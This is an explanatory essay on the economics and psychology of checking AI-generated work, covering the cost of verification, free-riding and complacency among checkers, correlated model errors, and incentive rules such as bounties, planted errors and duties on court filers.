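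More experienced experts work faster, but they may not be cheaper. If an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times the wage, the check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also worry about the supply of future experts, because people learn to check work by doing it. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations AI affects most.

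In the model, companies use AI wherever it is cheaper than a person, even for work that costs too much to check. Checkers then have to rely on samples, like the lawyer with 80 filings. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes this problem in software, where AI writes code faster than people can review it and companies often release it anyway.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on how it treats computing power, which lowers the cost of production but does not appear in the basic formula for checking. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers, whose cost would also fall as computing power grows, but warn that these may share the blind spots of the AI they check. They also accept that some work is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a checker can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct without knowing how the AI found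 it.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that AI has weakened a filter on research papers without making them much easier to check. Producing a plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which discouraged many people who had nothing serious to report. Reviewers can keep up only while the total time needed to check papers stays within the hours they have. If the number of papers doubles, each check has to take half as long. Cohen-Sasson gives a similar explanation for the extra dismissals, in which the filter is the effort of writing a complaint.

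Ma's main concern is validity, or whether the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer can often form a first view of whether a paper is new or important from the abstract. To judge validity, the reviewer has to trace each claim back through the methods, data and assumptions, and every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work. Ma therefore proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside the paper. If an author spends ten hours drawing the map and it saves 40 readers an hour each, the net saving is 30 hours.

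But the map is itself a public good. The author does the extra work and the readers benefit, so authors will be tempted not to draw one. Journals could require a map, but an AI could presumably produce a plausible one for a bad paper too. Ma's doubts about better AI also apply here. Even if the best systems become very reliable, paper mills, which sell papers to people who need publications, can keep using cheap, unreliable ones.

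### Can an opponent use the same AI?

The lawyer with 80 filings to check can use AI as readily as the people who wrote them. This argument is strongest for fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can show that a case does not exist or that its name and reference don't match. Even the weaker of the two systems above found most of these errors, so an opponent with an AI checker should be able to check far more filings than one working by hand.

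The evidence only partly supports the reply for altered quotations and misstated decisions. The checker needs the full opinion, and the newer system missed 28 percent of the altered quotations and 34 percent of the misstatements. Catching wrong page numbers is mainly a matter of access. A large firm might get that access by connecting an AI checker to Westlaw or Lexis, but a self-represented litigant using free sources could not.

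How easily people can check a citation depends on their access to case law. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database that covers courts across the country. Liu and colleagues note that American courts cannot expect the same of people without lawyers. But CanLII did not allow automated searches when they wrote, so even in Canada a free AI checker could not use it to check filings in bulk.

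The evidence that AI can catch errors is weakest for errors of scientific judgement. Ma cites tests in which AI systems missed many significant errors in research papers and struggled to assess whether results could be reproduced. Newer models may do better, but strong results on legal citations are not evidence that they will. None of the errors Liu and colleagues planted required the kind of judgement needed to assess the wet-decade survey in the river forecast.

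Opponents also have to adopt the tools. Cohen-Sasson expects courts to do so more slowly than litigants, because courts face purchasing rules, ethical standards and doubts about reliability. A private law firm has fewer obstacles, and the person who wrote the filing can run the same check before submitting it. If both sides check, most fabricated citations should disappear before a judge reads them, and the remaining errors will mostly be ones the AI checkers miss.

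## Do several checkers pay less attention than one?

Lack of time doesn't explain every missed error. At least three experts reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers with fabricated citations, and looking up a citation takes only minutes.

Suppose each of the ten states on the river has a hydrologist with a free week, and all ten approve a forecast that is too high. They may have been free-riding, each doing little because nine others were reading the same pages. They may have been complacent, reading everything but not expecting a mistake because earlier forecasts had always been right. Or they may all have worked hard but shared a blind spot, because none of them knew that the glacier survey came from an unusually wet decade.

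The treaty is equally wrong in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A reward for finding errors should change a free-rider's behaviour. It will do less for hydrologists who already believe they are trying, and nothing for those who lack the knowledge to find the errors. Experiments can sometimes distinguish these causes. Free-riders put less work into the task, while complacent checkers may spend just as long but find fewer errors. Checkers with a shared blind spot each do as well as they would alone, but adding another like them catches few extra errors.

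### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. The term covers both deliberate free-riding and easing off without noticing.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested this in two experiments where people did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. When partners expected only the team to be evaluated, each made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together found no more than one person did. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, each did about as well as a person working alone, and the teams found more failures than one person did.

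This looks like free-riding, since the prospect of individual feedback was enough to restore the effort. But loafing may not be the whole explanation. Suppose a person working alone catches 60 percent of the failures, and loafing cuts that by a quarter, to 45 percent. Two loafing partners who missed failures independently would together catch about 70 percent, still more than one person working alone. A 25 percent loss cancels the pair's advantage only if a person working alone catches at least 89 percent. If the solo rate was lower, either the partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiment was too small to detect the remaining advantage.

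Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, also found that two people did no better than one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 48 pairs of students and 48 individuals flew a simulated aircraft with a computerised aid that announced most events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

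On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a second crew member made no significant difference. Two independent monitors who each missed events at that rate would together have missed fewer than 10 percent. But the second crew member also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, so the experiment can't show whether that person was relying on the pilot or the aid, or was just busy.

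Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each one significantly reduced either kind of error. Participants who heard an explanation of the mistakes people typically make with such aids followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the standard training. They still missed as many unannounced events, perhaps because the aid had given them nothing to check.

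### Looking without seeing

People can also lose vigilance when they have no partner to rely on. In another experiment in the NASA report, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18.

Students with the aid underrated it. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it took over some of their responsibility tended to miss more. The aid still improved their overall score, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89, so taking it away would have led to more errors overall.

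Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for the same effect in people who inspect after a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half of them believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and they saw its marks. The marks were correct for the first 240 boards, but the robot missed five defects among the last 80. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, while students working alone found 4.2.

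The two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area of it with the mouse, and reported similar effort. Free-riders would probably have done less. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students still searched the boards but thought less about what they saw. The experiment did not measure mental effort, and a difference of one defect among 42 people is modest evidence. If this explanation is right, records of how long a delegation spent on a forecast would not reveal complacency.

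The robot was still useful. If the students left its correct marks in place, each pair of robot and student found about 94 of the 96 defects, while students working alone found about 77, or 80 percent. A reliable system and a checker who has become less attentive because of it can therefore be more accurate together than a checker working alone, though the remaining errors are those the system missed and the checker no longer expected.

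### When a second checker helps

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found that a second checker helped. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E, which appeared in about one image in ten. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second checker in a team, and teammates could not see each other's results. People working alone found 3.6 of every 9 targets, while the first and second checkers together found 6.4. Neither the first nor the second checkers searched for less time than people working alone.

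The two inspectors' misses were also close to independent. First inspectors found 50 percent of the targets and second inspectors found 46 percent. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have found about 73 percent, and they found 71 percent. Teams raised more false alarms, though, averaging 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for a person working alone.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a first inspector, who seemed very reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 and people working alone 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. Near the end, the marks stopped appearing even though the images still contained targets. Teams found 6.1 of the 9 targets in that part, compared with 3.2 for people working alone.

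Second inspectors also agreed somewhat less strongly that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Cymek takes this as a sign that they deliberately reduced their effort, perhaps because they saw their job as a quick second look. If so, they were free-riding to some extent, but not enough to cancel the benefit of having two inspectors.

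The 2024 paper also describes two earlier studies that help explain when loafing occurs. In one, people checking a document for errors spent less time and missed more when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In the other, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's ratings substantially reduced their effort, but the teams still found more defects than individuals did.

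The volunteer's dilemma suggests that ten states should tell each other who has checked the forecast, so that they don't all wait for someone else to do it. But a second state will probably check more carefully if it doesn't know what the first one found. The states could therefore announce who is checking and keep the findings sealed until everyone has finished.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, particularly for high-risk drugs. In Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of the doses, and nurses nearly always complied. But only 36 of these, or 1 percent, received an independent second check. For 92.5 percent, one nurse gave the other information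 that could influence the check.

These required double-checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check than without, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it. For those doses, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower, and the potential harm was lower too.

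A nurse who asks for a second opinion may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. Or nurses who ask may be more careful in general. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses' choices rather than assigning checks at random, so the difference doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better. It does suggest that when a rule requires a second check, both nurses can sign without both having checked.

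A 2019 review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that two checks are better than one. Of its 13 studies, only three were of good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association between double-checking and errors, and the third measured only whether staff followed the double-checking rule.

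An older study did find a small benefit. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, errors occurred in 2.98 of every 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. A double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes in the children's hospital, so if the older study's difference applied there, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of double-checking. That could be worthwhile for a drug that is fatal at ten times the intended dose, but probably not for every dose on a ward.

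*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* comes closest to separating skipped checks from failed ones. In a simulated emergency, 29 errors remained when nurses reached the double-check, and they caught none of them. In 14 cases, both nurses checked the step containing the error and accepted it. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step. More diligence might have caught some of those 15 errors. The 14 that passed a check are closer to a shared blind spot, although tired or hurried nurses can also miss a wrong number while looking at it.

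Skipping steps seems to be common. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists reasons such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse, none of which is free-riding. Nurses also skip checks when they see little risk or need, which is closer to complacency.

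### When checkers make the same mistake

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 20 percent and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each misses and r the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is then

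m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this gives 12 percent.

Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers don't influence each other. Suppose one error in ten is like the wet-decade survey, which everyone misses, and each checker independently misses 11 percent of the rest. Each still misses about 20 percent overall. Two checkers together miss 11 percent, and ten miss 10 percent. If all their misses were independent, ten checkers with the same 20 percent miss rate would together miss only one error in ten million.

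Free-riding and shared blind spots also make each other worse, because parties have less reason to check when they would all miss the same errors. In the earlier example, where a check finds an error only half the time and misses are independent, each of the ten states checks 19 percent of the time and an error survives 36 percent of the time. If all checks of a given error instead succeed or fail together, a second check adds nothing, so each state checks only 10 percent of the time and the error survives 68 percent of the time.

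Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These figures come from test questions, so they don't show how often two models would miss the same error in a forecast or a brief.

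Checkers that rely on the same sources can miss the same errors. In the citation-checking test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 missed 47 percent of the wrong page numbers and Claude Code missed 96 percent, so at least 43 percent must have gotten past both. The two systems come from different companies, but both relied largely on free copies of court opinions, which often lack the official page numbers. A third model using the same copies would probably have missed those errors too. GPT-5 missed 17 percent of the briefs that misstated what a case decided, and Claude Code missed 34 percent. Both would miss about 6 percent of these briefs if their misses were independent, and 17 percent if their misses overlapped as much as possible.

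Discussion does not necessarily correct shared errors, as Carro and colleagues found when three copies of one model had to reach a consensus.

Suppose two opposed parties, an upstream state and a downstream state, check with the same model, which misses 20 percent of errors. Each state reports only the errors that hurt it, so no error would be reported by both. Switching one state to a different but equally good model would therefore not reduce the number of missed errors.

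Sharing a model does damage when somebody else is supposed to catch what the injured side missed. If the parties' model misses 20 percent of errors, a mediator whose own checker also misses 20 percent, independently of that model, would reduce the undetected share to 4 percent. A mediator who used the parties' model would catch none of the remaining errors. The same applies to a judge who runs the same citation checker as the lawyers.

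Agreement between the parties would also be less reassuring than it looked. Suppose a forecast has a 10 percent chance of containing an error, and two honest checkers both report that they found nothing. If their misses are independent, the chance that it still contains an error is about 0.4 percent. If both used the same model, the chance is about 2.2 percent, the same as after a single check. Checking a forecast with the model that wrote it is worse still. If the model treated the wet decade as normal when writing the forecast, it will probably do so again when checking it.

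### How habits of checking might spread

Three theoretical papers from 2026 study what happens to checking when people can see how others use AI. They reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how other people's behaviour affects a person's own payoff.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn how good the AI is from experience, but only verification shows them clearly whether it was right. Accepting an answer unchecked gives them a vaguer and overly favourable impression. Biswas then adds social proof, which makes accepting the AI's answer more attractive when more of a person's neighbours did so in the previous round:

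benefit of accepting = usual benefit + s × share of neighbours who accepted without checking

As the strength of social proof, s, rises from 0 to 0.6, the share of people who verify falls from 29 percent to 0.2 percent. Without social proof, connecting people in a network makes them more alike but barely changes how much they rely on the AI overall.

People in the simulation stop checking because everyone around them has stopped, even though each of them suffers the consequences of their own errors. From outside, this collapse would look like free-riding, but nobody in the simulation benefits from anyone else's check.

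Making verification easier helped only a little. With a poor AI, hard tasks and s at 0.3, reducing the effort of verification by three quarters raised the share of people who verified from 4 to 12 percent, but people's choices on average fell slightly further short of the best available ones. The effect was weak because social proof outweighed the saved effort. If nine in ten neighbours accept answers unchecked, social proof adds 0.27 to the benefit of accepting, while easier verification saves a person only about 0.11 in effort on a typical hard task.

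Making other people's verification visible worked far better and led everyone to verify. But Biswas made this influence more than three times as strong as the opposing social proof, and weaker versions only partly restored verification. When Biswas varied many of the model's settings together under similar conditions, the effort of verifying affected overreliance more than any other factor. The simulation therefore doesn't show that making checks easier is generally useless.

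In Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, people check more when their neighbours do, the reverse of free-riding. Each person's best level of effort is

a = (θ − λμq)/c + (φ/c) × N

Here θ is the value of accuracy, c is the cost of effort, and N is the neighbours' effort, weighted by their influence. μ is the share of information that comes from AI, q is the distortion in that information, and λ measures how much this distortion discourages checking. The result depends on φ, which Bos and Bosi assume is positive. A positive φ means that a person's check is more productive when the neighbours check too.

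Suppose each person would put in an effort of 1 if nobody else checked, and each unit of the neighbours' effort adds half a unit to that person's own. Everyone then settles at an effort of 2. If each unit of the neighbours' effort instead reduced a person's own by half a unit, everyone would settle at about 0.67, and free-riding would return. The paper does not cover that case.

Whether φ is positive probably depends on the error. It should be negative for a fabricated citation, where checks are strategic substitutes, meaning each party has less reason to check when others do. It could be positive for the wet-decade survey, where checks may be complements, meaning each party has more reason to check when others do.

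Bos and Bosi also assume that a worse AI discourages checking, because noisier information takes longer to verify. In the volunteer's dilemma, a worse AI encourages checking. Both effects are plausible. A reader may check a forecast with a few suspicious numbers but give up on one where every page needs work.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes the choice between checking AI output and accepting it as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two consulting firms each gain 3 if both check and 1 if neither does. If only one checks, that firm gains 0 and the other gains 4. Each firm does better by not checking, whatever the other does, which isn't true in a volunteer's dilemma.

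Hila argues that skipping checks can also become locked in, because the advantages of working the same way as everyone else can outweigh a decline in quality. For example, if widespread unchecked use lowers the value of a firm's reports from 10 to 7 but compatibility with other firms adds 5, the firm's payoff rises from 10 to 12. Hila also thinks that a minority who care about accuracy may keep checking, and that open discussion can create a norm of checking.

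| Model | How others affect a person's own checking | Assumption behind this | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Their checks reduce it | One check protects everyone | Proof, with mixed support from experiments |
| Biswas | Their unchecked use reduces it | People gain from doing what neighbours visibly do | Mainly simulation |
| Bos and Bosi | Their checks increase it | Neighbours' checks make one's own more productive | Proof |
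| Hila | It doesn't pay, whatever they do | Not checking always gives the higher individual payoff | Conceptual argument |

None of the three 2026 papers fits its model to data on real users. Biswas suggests an experiment that changes whether people can see their colleagues verifying AI answers. It should test separately the effects of seeing that a colleague has checked the same document and seeing that colleagues usually check their own. The behavior of Cymek's second inspectors suggests that people relax when a reliable partner has already examined the same image. Someone who sees colleagues checking other documents doesn't have that reason to relax, and may learn that checking is a normal part of the job.

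## Which rules give someone a reason to check?

Seeing colleagues check may spread a habit, but a mediator, a court or a journal can also change what a check costs or earns. By the logic of the volunteer's dilemma, a party checks if

q × G × (1 − p)^(n−1) > c

As before, q is the chance of an error, c is the cost of a check, and each of the other n − 1 parties checks with probability p. G is what the party gains by finding an error, including any loss it avoids. Every rule in the table changes at least one of these quantities.

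| Rule | What it mainly changes | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each error found | Gain from finding an error | Whoever offers the bounty | Models |
| Planted errors | Chance that there is an error to find | Whoever orders the work | Tests on airport screeners |
| Reward for visible checking | Cost of a check | The employer | A model |
| Named checker | Number of parties who share the task | The checker, unless others contribute | Laboratory experiments |
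| Duty on the party that files | Loss from missing an error | That party | Rules in force since June 2026 |
| Compulsory links to sources | Cost of a check | The party that files | A proposal |
| Duty on the opponent | Loss from missing an error | The opponent's client | Individual court decisions |
| Shared record of checks in science | Cost of a check, and credit for it | Not settled | A proposal |

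### Paying for errors

Suppose the mediator on the river offers a bounty for any error in the forecast, and a hydrologist with no stake in the water considers looking for one. A check costs $2 million. To break even, the hydrologist needs a bounty of $20 million if one forecast in ten is wrong, or $2 billion if one in a thousand is. The mediator would still pay only $2 million per forecast on average, but in the second case the hydrologist would typically check hundreds of forecasts before earning anything. The bounty in Cheredina and Lukyanov's model avoided this problem because the forecast had a 50% chance of being faulty.

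Researchers who study blockchains call this the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, and it is reliable only if they check each other's entries. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) state the dilemma as a theorem. If an honest entry always passes a check and checking costs something, no system of payments can keep both the submitters and the checkers honest all the time. This is because when everybody submits honest entries, a checker who reports "pass" without looking earns as much as one who looks, and saves the cost. Fines for approving a bad entry have the same weakness as bounties, because a checker who expects no bad entries expects no fines. The same problem arises with an AI system, honest or not, if it is right often enough that a checker expects to gain little by looking.

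Paying for the check itself, whatever it finds, doesn't help either, because people can claim to have checked.

### Planting errors on purpose

Another solution is to make sure that there are errors to find. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed a system called TrueBit, in which strangers perform long computations for each other through the Ethereum blockchain. It works as follows:

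1. A customer posts a task and pays for the answer, plus a tax that funds prizes for checkers.
2. A lottery picks a solver, who prepares one correct and one incorrect answer and commits to both in coded form.
3. A random draw then determines which answer the solver must publish. On average, the solver has to publish the incorrect one in one task out of a thousand.
4. Checkers redo the computation and decide whether to challenge the answer before they learn whether it was a planted error.
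5. A checker who challenges a planted error wins a jackpot, and the solver reveals the correct answer. A checker who challenges a correct answer loses a deposit.

Suppose redoing a task costs $10 and solvers make a genuine mistake once in 100,000 tasks. A $10,000 prize for finding genuine mistakes is worth an average of 10 cents per check, so nobody will bother. If errors are planted in one task in 1,000, the same prize for finding those is worth $10 per check, which covers the cost. Checkers can't tell planted errors from genuine mistakes, so they find the genuine ones too.

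If two checkers challenge the same planted error, each gets half the jackpot. Three get a quarter each, and four get an eighth each. This stops a checker from collecting more by using several names, but it makes the system expensive. For six checkers to earn $10 each per task, the jackpot has to be $320,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the tax would be between 5 and 50 times the cost of the computation, so the customer in this example would pay an extra $50 to $500. In return, if an average of five independent checkers examine each task, an attacker has less than a 1 percent chance of getting a false answer past all of them.

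Cheats can also exploit the jackpots. An attacker could find one planted error and challenge it under a hundred names, which would reduce the prize to almost nothing. Honest checkers might then leave, and the attacker could submit a false answer that nobody examines. A solver could also discourage checking by announcing that an answer is not a planted error. A later patch gives half of the solver's deposit to anyone who reports such a leak. The case for TrueBit's security rests on reasoning about attackers who want to make money, and does not include a trial.

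TrueBit's method would be hard to apply to a river forecast. A computation gives the same result every time, so the solver and the challenger can narrow their dispute to a single step, which the network then reruns. Nobody can rerun a judgement about whether a wet decade makes a runoff figure misleading. The mediator could easily plant a nonexistent survey and remove it before the states sign, but planting a subtle error takes as much expertise as finding one. If the mediator plants only fake surveys, the delegations will learn to look for those.

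Planted errors also don't stop a dishonest checker from hiding a genuine error or inventing one, because they reveal only whether the checker looked. Zhao and colleagues therefore base each checker's pay on how their report compares with another checker's. Suppose one document in ten carries a planted mark that any reader will notice, and two checkers work separately. Each earns $90 if both report a mark, earns $10 if neither does, and loses $90 if they disagree. If the other checker reads the document, a checker who also reads it earns $18 on average. One who reports "no mark" without reading earns nothing on average, because the $90 loss on the one marked document in ten cancels the $10 earned on each of the other nine.

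But if both checkers report "no mark" without reading, each earns $10 every time. Zhao and colleagues design their payments to withstand some collusion, but their basic guarantee assumes the other checkers are honest. Paying for agreement is also risky when both checkers use the same AI, since they would earn money for making the same mistake.

### What happens at airports

Airports already use planted errors. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they noticed them. Planting errors this way addresses inattention more than free-riding. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

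In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues reported that 125 newly trained American airport screeners also found a smaller share of threats when threats were rare. The screeners then searched bags, half of which contained a threat, and were told after each bag whether they had been right. When threats became rare again, they detected more of them than they had at first. They had also become more willing to call something a threat, which tends to cause more false alarms.

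This result is encouraging for planted errors, though the screeners saw many threats in a short test, while threat image projection spreads a few over a working day. For the river forecast, it suggests giving each hydrologist a few practice documents full of known errors, with the answers, shortly before the real document. That would cost far less than a jackpot and wouldn't put false figures in the treaty.

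### Rewarding visible checking

An employer who can see how much checking a worker does can pay for it directly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The employer loses more from a failure than the worker does, so the worker may sensibly check less than the employer would like.

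The chance that the worker notices an AI error is

1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where α is the worker's checking ability and s is the effort spent on checking, both between 0 and 1. A full unit of effort costs the worker 1. The employer offers a reward of 0.2 per unit, which covers a fifth of that cost. The table applies the model to a worker of medium speed, who would use the AI with or without the reward.

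| Checking ability (α) | AI errors noticed without the reward | AI errors noticed with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.20 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 40% | 47% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 62% |

The reward doesn't get the weakest checkers to check, because they would find so few errors that checking wouldn't be worthwhile even at four fifths of the cost. The employer mainly pays the best checkers for checking they would have done anyway. The reward has the largest proportional effect on workers of modest ability, who were already close to finding checking worthwhile.

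The reward lowers some workers' success rates. Without it, a worker with a speed of 0.75 on the model's scale from 0 to 1 and a checking ability of 0.22 does the task by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time. The employer rewards only the checking of AI output, so with the reward the worker gives the task to the AI, notices a quarter of its errors, and succeeds about 72 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues find that the reward reduces harmful delegation overall, but an employer would do better not to offer it to people who succeed more often without the AI.

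They also show how to estimate the model's quantities from records of clinicians reading medical images. Working alone, one clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 conditions in 45 percent of 38 cases. With an AI's output, the clinician took about a third less time but agreed in only 39 percent of the cases. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and the exercise does not test whether a reward would have helped.

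The model assumes that the employer sees real effort. In an office, the employer is more likely to see a log of which sources the worker opened and for how long, or a form with every box ticked. A worker can click on each link without reading anything, leave a document open over lunch, or get an AI to write the checking notes. If faking a unit of effort costs 0.05 and earns 0.2, even the weakest checkers will claim the reward. Logs can be misleading even when nobody is cheating, because complacent checkers may spend as long as attentive ones, as in the circuit-board experiment.

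An employer can audit the logs by planting errors. If it hides ten in a month's documents, a worker who claims full effort but finds none would have to explain why. The employer would have to vary the errors, though, because an AI that can write checking notes can also spot cases that don't exist.

### Naming one checker

When ten states share the task of checking, the cheapest remedy may be to assign it to one of them. In the earlier example, this cut the expected cost from $20 million to $2 million, or $200,000 per state if they split it. Cymek's monitoring experiments support the idea, since partners who expected individual feedback did not loaf.

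A state chosen to check the forecast still needs a reason to do so. If the forecast is wrong one time in a hundred, that state expects to lose only $1 million by not checking, while a check costs $2 million. Suppose the other states can penalise it for any error it missed, and half of those errors are discovered. The penalty would have to be $200 million to make up the difference, and it would have to rise as the AI improved.

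If everyone relies on one checker, they also all miss the errors that checker misses. When the two sides have opposed interests, each needs its own checker. This doubles the cost to $4 million, but it is still cheaper than leaving the five states on each side to wait for one another to check.

### Duties on the party that files

Courts can make whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), announced a new statewide requirement, effective 15 June. Anyone who signs a court filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". This applies to lawyers and to people without lawyers, whether or not they used AI. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. An older part of the same court rule, about whether there are good grounds for a filing,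 applies only to the best of the signer's knowledge. The new part has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly trusted a fake citation has still broken the rule, although the court can choose not to impose a penalty.

The Florida court also barred local courts from requiring their own AI disclosures and certificates, which had varied from court to court. New York gives its courts more choice. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June, says that filers should not have to disclose their use of AI. It offers individual courts an optional model rule, under which anyone who signs a paper prepared with AI certifies that they have reviewed it carefully and that it contains no fabricated material. Florida requires signers to vouch only for the result, not for having reviewed it.

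The main objection is that such rules add little. National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) argues that AI certificates repeat what federal Rule 11 already requires of anyone who signs a filing, and that they "change paperwork, not practice". At least 300 American judges had issued orders on AI by the end of 2025, but the number of known cases kept rising. Lawyers were also using AI more, so the number might have risen faster without the orders. A fair test would compare similar courts with and without a rule. Florida's rule should make this easier because it has a clear starting date.

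A good reason to put the duty on the filer is that a much smaller fine makes checking worthwhile for the filer than for the opposing lawyer. Suppose that looking up every citation in a brief costs $400 and that a court discovers and punishes half of all fakes left in. An unedited draft from GPT-5.1 with twenty case citations has a 74 percent chance of containing a fake, so a fine of about $1,100 is enough to make checking worthwhile for the lawyer filing it. An opposing lawyer who knows only that one brief in fifty contains a fake would need to face a fine of $40,000 for missing it.

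The fine on the filer works only if someone else is likely to notice a fake. If courts punished one fake in twenty instead of one in two, the fine would have to be about $10,800. So if opponents and judges checked less because filers now sign a certificate, the certificate would become less effective.

### Making a check cheaper for everyone

The National Law Review proposes that courts require every citation to link to an official source or a reputable database. The filer would have to find each case to link to it, and the opponent and the judge could open it with one click. If links cut each lookup from six minutes to one, the lawyer with 60 hours a month could check 120 filings instead of 20.

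A link is weaker evidence than the proposal suggests, because it can lead to a real case other than the one cited, just as a few of the fabricated NeurIPS references linked to the wrong papers. A Westlaw link is also of little use to someone without a subscription. The proposed rule normally exempts people without lawyers, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database. Including them would burden the people with the least access to case law, but exempting them leaves out most of the known problem.

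Requiring links is at least practical. Since 2020, New York's Commercial Division has required links to documents in the court's electronic files and has let judges require links to legal authorities.

### Duties on the opponent

Courts have so far pushed opponents to check citations mainly by withholding fees and, in one case, by refusing to hear a complaint about fake ones. Barago, like Dawson, thinks lawyers' existing duties suggest they should check their opponents' citations, and cites the model rule on diligence. UIC Law Library sees a trend in recent rulings towards expecting every party to check every citation, though there is still no formal duty to do so.

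Unlike a duty on the filer, a formal duty on the opponent to check would reach filers who don't care about penalties. It would also save judges work. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the court complained that tracking down false citations and questioning the lawyers creates "a case within a case". But the opponent's client would pay for the check despite having done nothing wrong, and as the $40,000 figure shows, the penalty would have to be severe if it were the opposing lawyer's only reason to look. It makes more sense to award opponents fees for the errors they report than to punish them for those they miss.

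### Sharing checks in science

When nobody is an opponent and no single reader gains enough from checking to do it alone, the group can pay for checks collectively, as TrueBit's customers do through the tax. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a shared record of checks for science. Researchers already check papers when they teach them, cite them or reuse their code, but most of what they learn stays in private notes. The shared record would store each finding with the exact claim and the version of the paper it concerns, so later readers wouldn't have to repeat the work.

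The record would distinguish eight levels of checking. The lowest are notes on what a paper is about and what it claims. Next are checks of a single citation or step in a proof, followed by detailed audits, running the paper's code, reproducing its results, and replicating them with new evidence. The highest level is successful use in later work. Keeping the levels separate prevents a hundred quick endorsements from outweighing one careful audit. Contributors would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, which should make them less likely to relax as second inspectors do when they see a reliable partner's marks.

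Contributors would get credit in the form of records that others can cite. The system would also suggest who should check what, using a score:

priority = (fit × uncertainty × value × neglect × independence × expected gain) / cost

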